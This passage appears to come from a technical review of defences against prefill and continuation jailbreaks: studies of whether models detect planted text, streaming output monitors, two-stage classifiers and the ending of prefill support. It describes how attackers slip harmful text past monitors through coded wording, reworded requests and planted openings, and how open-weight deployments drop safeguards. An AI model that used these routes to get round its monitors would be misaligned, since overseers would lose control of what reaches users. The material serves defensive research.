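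The last column matters less for a prefill, because the attacker supplied the opening and the danger lies in what the model adds. When the prefill is an unfinished harmful sentence, the model writes the harmful part before it refuses, so a service has to delete that part or hold it back.

All of these methods assume that the attacker does not control the software. Someone who runs an open model can forbid the reset token, leave out the checks or train the protection away.

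### When the model can tell that text was planted

A model might abandon a harmful opening more easily if it could tell that someone else had written it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, took part in a study of this ability, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). The study distinguishes detection, in which the model says when asked that it did not write the text, from resistance, in which it moves away from the text's position.

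A model might refuse to continue harmful text whoever wrote it, so Wang and colleagues used harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then planted text arguing for the option the model had not chosen, placing it in the model's reasoning, in the first 25 or so words of its answer, or in an earlier turn.

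Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written itself. It did not reliably resist the insertions it detected. When the text was planted at the start of the answer, the arrangement most like a jailbreak, Opus disowned the text but still followed it in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it returned to its own preference without disowning the text.

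Detecting planted reasoning and resisting it also depended on different features of the text. When a different model reworded the planted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often but did not consistently resist it more. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference. A model may therefore recover because the content conflicts with its training, whether or not it detects that the text was planted.

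Models also seldom disown text unless prompted to. When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue altered conversations, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever disowned any of the text. In one case, where the planted turns had the assistant boasting about fraud, Opus 4.5 refused to continue and wrote that these were not things it would say.

In conversations where the planted turns described serious misbehaviour, Opus 4.5 disowned the text 88% of the time when asked. There were no genuine examples of such behaviour for comparison, so it may sometimes have disowned the text simply because it described something bad. Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work on a set of coding tasks. Hidden formatting tags also revealed that some of the text was planted, and removing them changed the results.

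Wang and colleagues did not test whether greater awareness would make a model refuse more harmful requests, but their results complicate the use of prefills to measure recovery. If a model refuses after 100 prefilled tokens partly because it did not write them, it may be less likely to stop after 100 harmful tokens of its own, just as models often leave their own ordinary mistakes uncorrected.

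## How quickly can an outside monitor cut off a harmful answer?

A model committed to a harmful answer rarely stops itself. A streaming monitor is a classifier that checks an answer while the model is writing it. It can cut the answer off from outside, much like the independent stop process in the race model. But the monitor also takes time, and users may read harmful text before it stops the answer.

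### Onset, stopping time and exposure

Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, give a formal measure of what this delay costs. They studied a generator that makes video in short chunks and shows each chunk as soon as it is ready. Harm onset, *ν*, is the first chunk that a viewer should not see. The stopping time, *τ*, is the chunk at which a guard halts the video. If *h*(*t*) is the number of harmful frames in chunk *t*, the exposure is

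*E* = *h*(*ν*) + *h*(*ν*+1) + … + *h*(*τ*−1)

The sum leaves out chunk *τ* because the guard withholds it. If the guard never acts, the sum runs to the end of the video. If it acts at or before the onset, the exposure is zero.

For text, each chunk can be a single token, with *h* equal to 1 for a harmful token and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose an answer turns harmful at token 41 and the monitor cuts it off before token 71. The detection delay is 30 tokens, and the exposure is the number of those tokens that are harmful.

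A guard that stopped everything would have an exposure of zero, so Cao and colleagues also report how often each guard interrupts harmless videos.

### A worked example

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, the service checks the answer every 20 tokens, and each check takes 0.2 seconds. In the worst case, the harm begins just after a check. The model then writes 20 tokens before the next check and another 10 while the classifier is working, so 30 tokens pass before the answer stops. In general,

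longest delay = *n* + *v* × *w*

where *n* is the number of tokens between checks, *v* the writing speed in tokens per second and *w* the time per check in seconds. If the harm is equally likely to begin anywhere between two checks, the average delay is about 20 tokens.

The service can hide all 30 tokens by always holding back the latest 30, but this delays the text by 0.6 seconds. Checking every 10 tokens would reduce the most the model can produce before the cut to 20 tokens and the delay to 0.4 seconds, but it would require twice as many checks. With the original settings, a model that wrote 200 tokens a second would produce up to 60 tokens before the cut, although holding them back would delay the text by only 0.3 seconds.

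These figures assume that the classifier can recognise the harm from the first harmful token. If it needs 40 harmful tokens, the longest delay rises to 69 tokens, and the user could read 39 of them despite the 30-token buffer. A fast classifier is therefore of little use if it needs a long stretch of harmful text to recognise the harm.

### How early do monitors detect harm?

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Streaming Content Monitor, a separate language model that scores each new token of an answer and stops the answer once it has counted *k* harmful tokens.

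To train the monitor, the researchers needed to know which parts of an answer were harmful. Their dataset, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 pairs of requests and answers. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless, and the researchers then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful words. This rule is crude, but they had found two more elaborate methods less reliable.

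The largest version of the monitor caught 97.2% of harmful answers and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. On average it needed only the first 18% of a harmful answer. It caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens, and over 80% within the first 30%.

The 18% is measured from the start of the answer, not from where the harm begins, so it does not measure the detection delay. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, and 18% of that is about 75 words. If the harm began at word 70, the monitor detected it within about 5 words, but if it began at word 5, the user could have read about 70 words of harmful text.

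Some of the early detection may also come from the request, because the monitor reads it along with the answer. Nearly 99% of FineHarm's harmful answers follow a harmful request. A rule that flagged every harmful request without reading the answers would classify about 79% of the dataset correctly.

*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba's AAIG group, reports even earlier detection. Of the unsafe answers it caught, this monitor flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of their tokens and 92.3% within the first 20%. These figures are also measured from the start of the answer, and they exclude the answers it missed, where exposure is largest. They were obtained by scoring every token. PGuard can also score every tenth token to save time, which delays detection by up to nine tokens.

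### Why unfinished answers are hard to judge

A monitor has to judge each part of an answer without knowing what comes next. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage that mentions how people overdose to explain how to prevent it. A monitor may stop the answer at the word "overdose". It can also miss harmful material when a jailbreak leads the model to write it in harmless-looking words whose meaning becomes clear only later.

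Checking an answer more often makes false alarms more likely. If each check independently has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless answer, checking every token of a 500-token answer gives a 39% chance of a false stop, compared with 2.5% for checking every 20 tokens. In practice, checks on neighbouring tokens tend to agree, so the increase is usually smaller.

Li, Sheng and colleagues trained classifiers on complete answers and then applied them to unfinished ones. A classifier with 7 billion parameters wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it checked them whole, but wrongly stopped 36.8% when it checked them token by token, even though the researchers had tuned the number of harmful classifications needed to stop an answer.

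Requiring more evidence before stopping an answer reduces false alarms but delays the cutoff. As Li, Sheng and colleagues raised this requirement (*k*), the share of stopped answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%.

Averaging has a similar effect. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that combines each new raw score *g* with the previous average *m*:

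*m*(*t*) = 0.3 × *g*(*t*) + 0.7 × *m*(*t*−1)

Averaging the scores across tokens reduces the influence of a single odd token. But if the raw score jumps from 0 to 1 when the harm begins, the average takes two tokens to pass a threshold of 0.5 and seven to pass 0.9.

Training a monitor on unfinished answers can reduce false alarms without such a long wait. In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small monitor that reads the activations of the model it protects and keeps a running memory of the evidence. Their training data had only one label per answer, so they trained the monitor to treat the first 10 tokens as harmless, match the label at the last 10, and avoid switching its verdict back and forth in between.

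To measure accuracy, they used F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, with recall *R*, the share of harmful answers that the monitor flags:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

On one dataset, Kelp without the special training scored 0.84 when it judged complete answers, but only 0.51 when any flagged token stopped the answer. The training raised the second score to 0.83. A likely drawback is that the monitor learns to overlook harm in the first 10 tokens, where a model may begin to comply.

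In another test, Kelp reduced the share of harmful answers from 16.5% to 2.0%. Li, Wu and colleagues replaced every flagged answer with a refusal, wherever in the answer the flag came, so the result applies to a service that withholds the whole answer until the monitor has finished. A service that shows text immediately would expose users to more harm.

### Monitors that look ahead

A monitor that predicts harm before it appears can make up for its own delay. If the full delay is 30 tokens and the monitor raises the alarm 20 tokens before the onset, only 10 tokens pass after the onset.

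AERIC is trained to make such predictions. If the harm begins at token *o*, the training label at token *t* is positive when

0 ≤ *o* − *t* ≤ *H*

where *H* is how far ahead the monitor looks. Two more scores adjust the prediction. One lowers the alarm when the answer seems supportive or cautious, and the other compares the model's activations with those for safe and unsafe answers to the same request.

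AERIC raised an alarm within 64 tokens for 47% to 74% of the harmful requests in two sets, depending on the model and the set. Stopping at the alarm withheld an average of 24 to 42 tokens. The researchers chose a threshold that allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless examples in separate data, which would be far too many for most services.

The number of withheld tokens is also a poor measure of the harm prevented. All the requests were harmful, but the models may have refused some of them, and stopping a refusal prevents no harm. A better measure would be how far each alarm came before the onset.

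FreoStream looks ahead differently, mainly to avoid stopping harmless answers. When its fast monitor flags a token, a second model predicts how the answer will continue and reasons about the whole answer. The service stops the answer only if the second model also classifies it as unsafe.

With GPT-4o as the protected model, FreoStream let through 12.5% of jailbreaks and caused 7.2% of harmless but sensitive requests to be refused. Without the second model, the figures were 12.0% and 28.7%. Looking ahead therefore prevented about three quarters of the wrong refusals but let slightly more attacks succeed.

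The answering model keeps writing while the second model reasons, so the user doesn't have to wait but may see more of a harmful answer. If the reasoning took two seconds, a model writing 50 tokens a second would produce another 100 tokens before the verdict. To keep the user from seeing them, the service would have to hold those tokens back, which would bring back the wait.

### A cheap check before a careful one

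False stops matter more when harmful answers are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor stops 95% of harmful answers and 2.5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it will stop 95 harmful ones and about 2,500 harmless ones. Many systems therefore use a monitor that needs little compute to choose which answers a slower, more accurate one should examine.

Cao and colleagues measured the benefit on 599 videos. Their guard, which needs little compute, reads the generator's activations before the frames appear, and a video language model then checks the chunks that the guard flags.

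| Guard | Harmful frames shown, out of 81 | Harmless videos interrupted | Frames checked per harmless video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0% | 0 |
| Cheap guard alone | 6.61 | 4.4% | 0 |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 1.8% | 80.1 |
| Cheap guard, then video model | 2.35 | 0.4% | 5.3 |

The combination did about a fifteenth of the checking and still prevented most of the exposure. Checking the same number of chunks at random left 37.20 harmful frames, so the benefit came from choosing the right chunks. However, the same video model helped determine which chunks counted as harmful, which may have improved its results.

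In this test, a filter that read only the request prevented all exposure, because every harmful request was worded openly. When Cao and colleagues had a model reword the blocked requests, 42% got past the filter. The resulting videos showed an average of 14.93 harmful frames without a guard and 2.59 with the two-stage guard.

Anthropic has applied the two-stage approach to chatbot answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the model's tokens in batches as it writes them. A probe on the model's activations screens every conversation. If it flags one, a second probe and a separate language model judge it together.

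The classifiers judge the answer together with the request, because an attacker can ask for an answer in coded language that looks harmless by itself. In an early test of this approach, attackers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against an older system that judged requests and answers separately. The rate fell by about half, but with so few weaknesses the difference could be due to chance.

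The final system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, down from 0.38% for the previous generation, and cost about a fortieth as much to run as a single large classifier. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attacker found a method that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts had broken an earlier two-stage version that did not use probes.

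These tests measure whether a useful answer gets through. For weapons, that may matter more than exposure, because a few sentences of a long procedure may be of little use, but a single sentence of abusive or graphic text can do harm.

Anthropic also runs classifiers with its commercial models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model has one for biology and one for cybersecurity. When either one blocks a request, the developer's software receives a refusal code and the policy area concerned.

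### Comparing the monitors

Each monitor's makers chose their own tests, so their headline results are hard to compare. PGuard's developers tested several monitors on the same data, including the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, which uses a separate language model to judge each token. The table shows the results for versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Monitor | F1 on FineHarm | Average F1 on eight datasets | Harmless WildChat answers stopped |
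|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | 0.973 | 0.782 | 9.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 0.960 | 0.830 | 1.9% |
| PGuard | 0.943 | 0.858 | 4.4% |

The Streaming Content Monitor did best on FineHarm, its own dataset, but had the lowest average across all eight datasets. On real conversations from WildChat, it stopped about four times as many harmless answers as it had on FineHarm. A monitor's results on familiar data therefore don't reliably predict how it will perform in use. PGuard had the highest average but stopped more than twice as many harmless answers as Qwen3Guard.

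Even tests of the same monitor can give different results. PGuard's developers found that Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter streaming version wrongly flagged 0.13% of answers on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. Wang and colleagues reported that 22.7% of requests in a harder part of that benchmark were wrongly refused when they used the same monitor. They judged the final responses, so their figure may include refusals by the protected model itself.

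The 0.05% that Anthropic reports is much lower than most of these rates, but its classifiers have fewer kinds of answer to stop because they cover only a few kinds of weapon, while PGuard covers nine broad areas of risk.

Monitors that read the protected model's own activations add little time. Kelp increased the time to write 1,024 tokens from 22.7 to 23.1 seconds. In its own tests, AERIC increased response time by 2.3% on average, while a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard increased it by 79.4%. But monitors that read activations need access to them, and developers usually have to train these monitors separately for each model.

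### Removing the attacker's head start

A company can also stop users from writing the start of the model's answer. Anthropic once encouraged developers to write these openings, called prefills. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended them for skipping introductions, enforcing a data format and keeping a character consistent in roleplay.

Anthropic dropped support for prefilled answers in Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The notes give no reason, so safety may not have been the motive. A week earlier, Anthropic had taken structured outputs, another way for developers to enforce a format, out of beta testing for three older models.

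The restriction also applied to at least one later model. In the Databricks forum post *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn quotes a Claude Opus 4.7 error message that the conversation "must end with a user message".

This rule removes the simplest head start. Attackers can still put the opening of an answer in their own message, though this failed against Llama 2 in tests by Deng and colleagues. The rule does not prevent continuation jailbreaks or requests for a one-letter answer. It covers only the end of the conversation, so a developer can still invent earlier replies by the model.

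Such a rule cannot protect an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model controls the software that assembles its input and can put any text after the marker that opens the model's turn. Cao and colleagues note that even request filters do not run in open-weight deployments of the video generators they studied.
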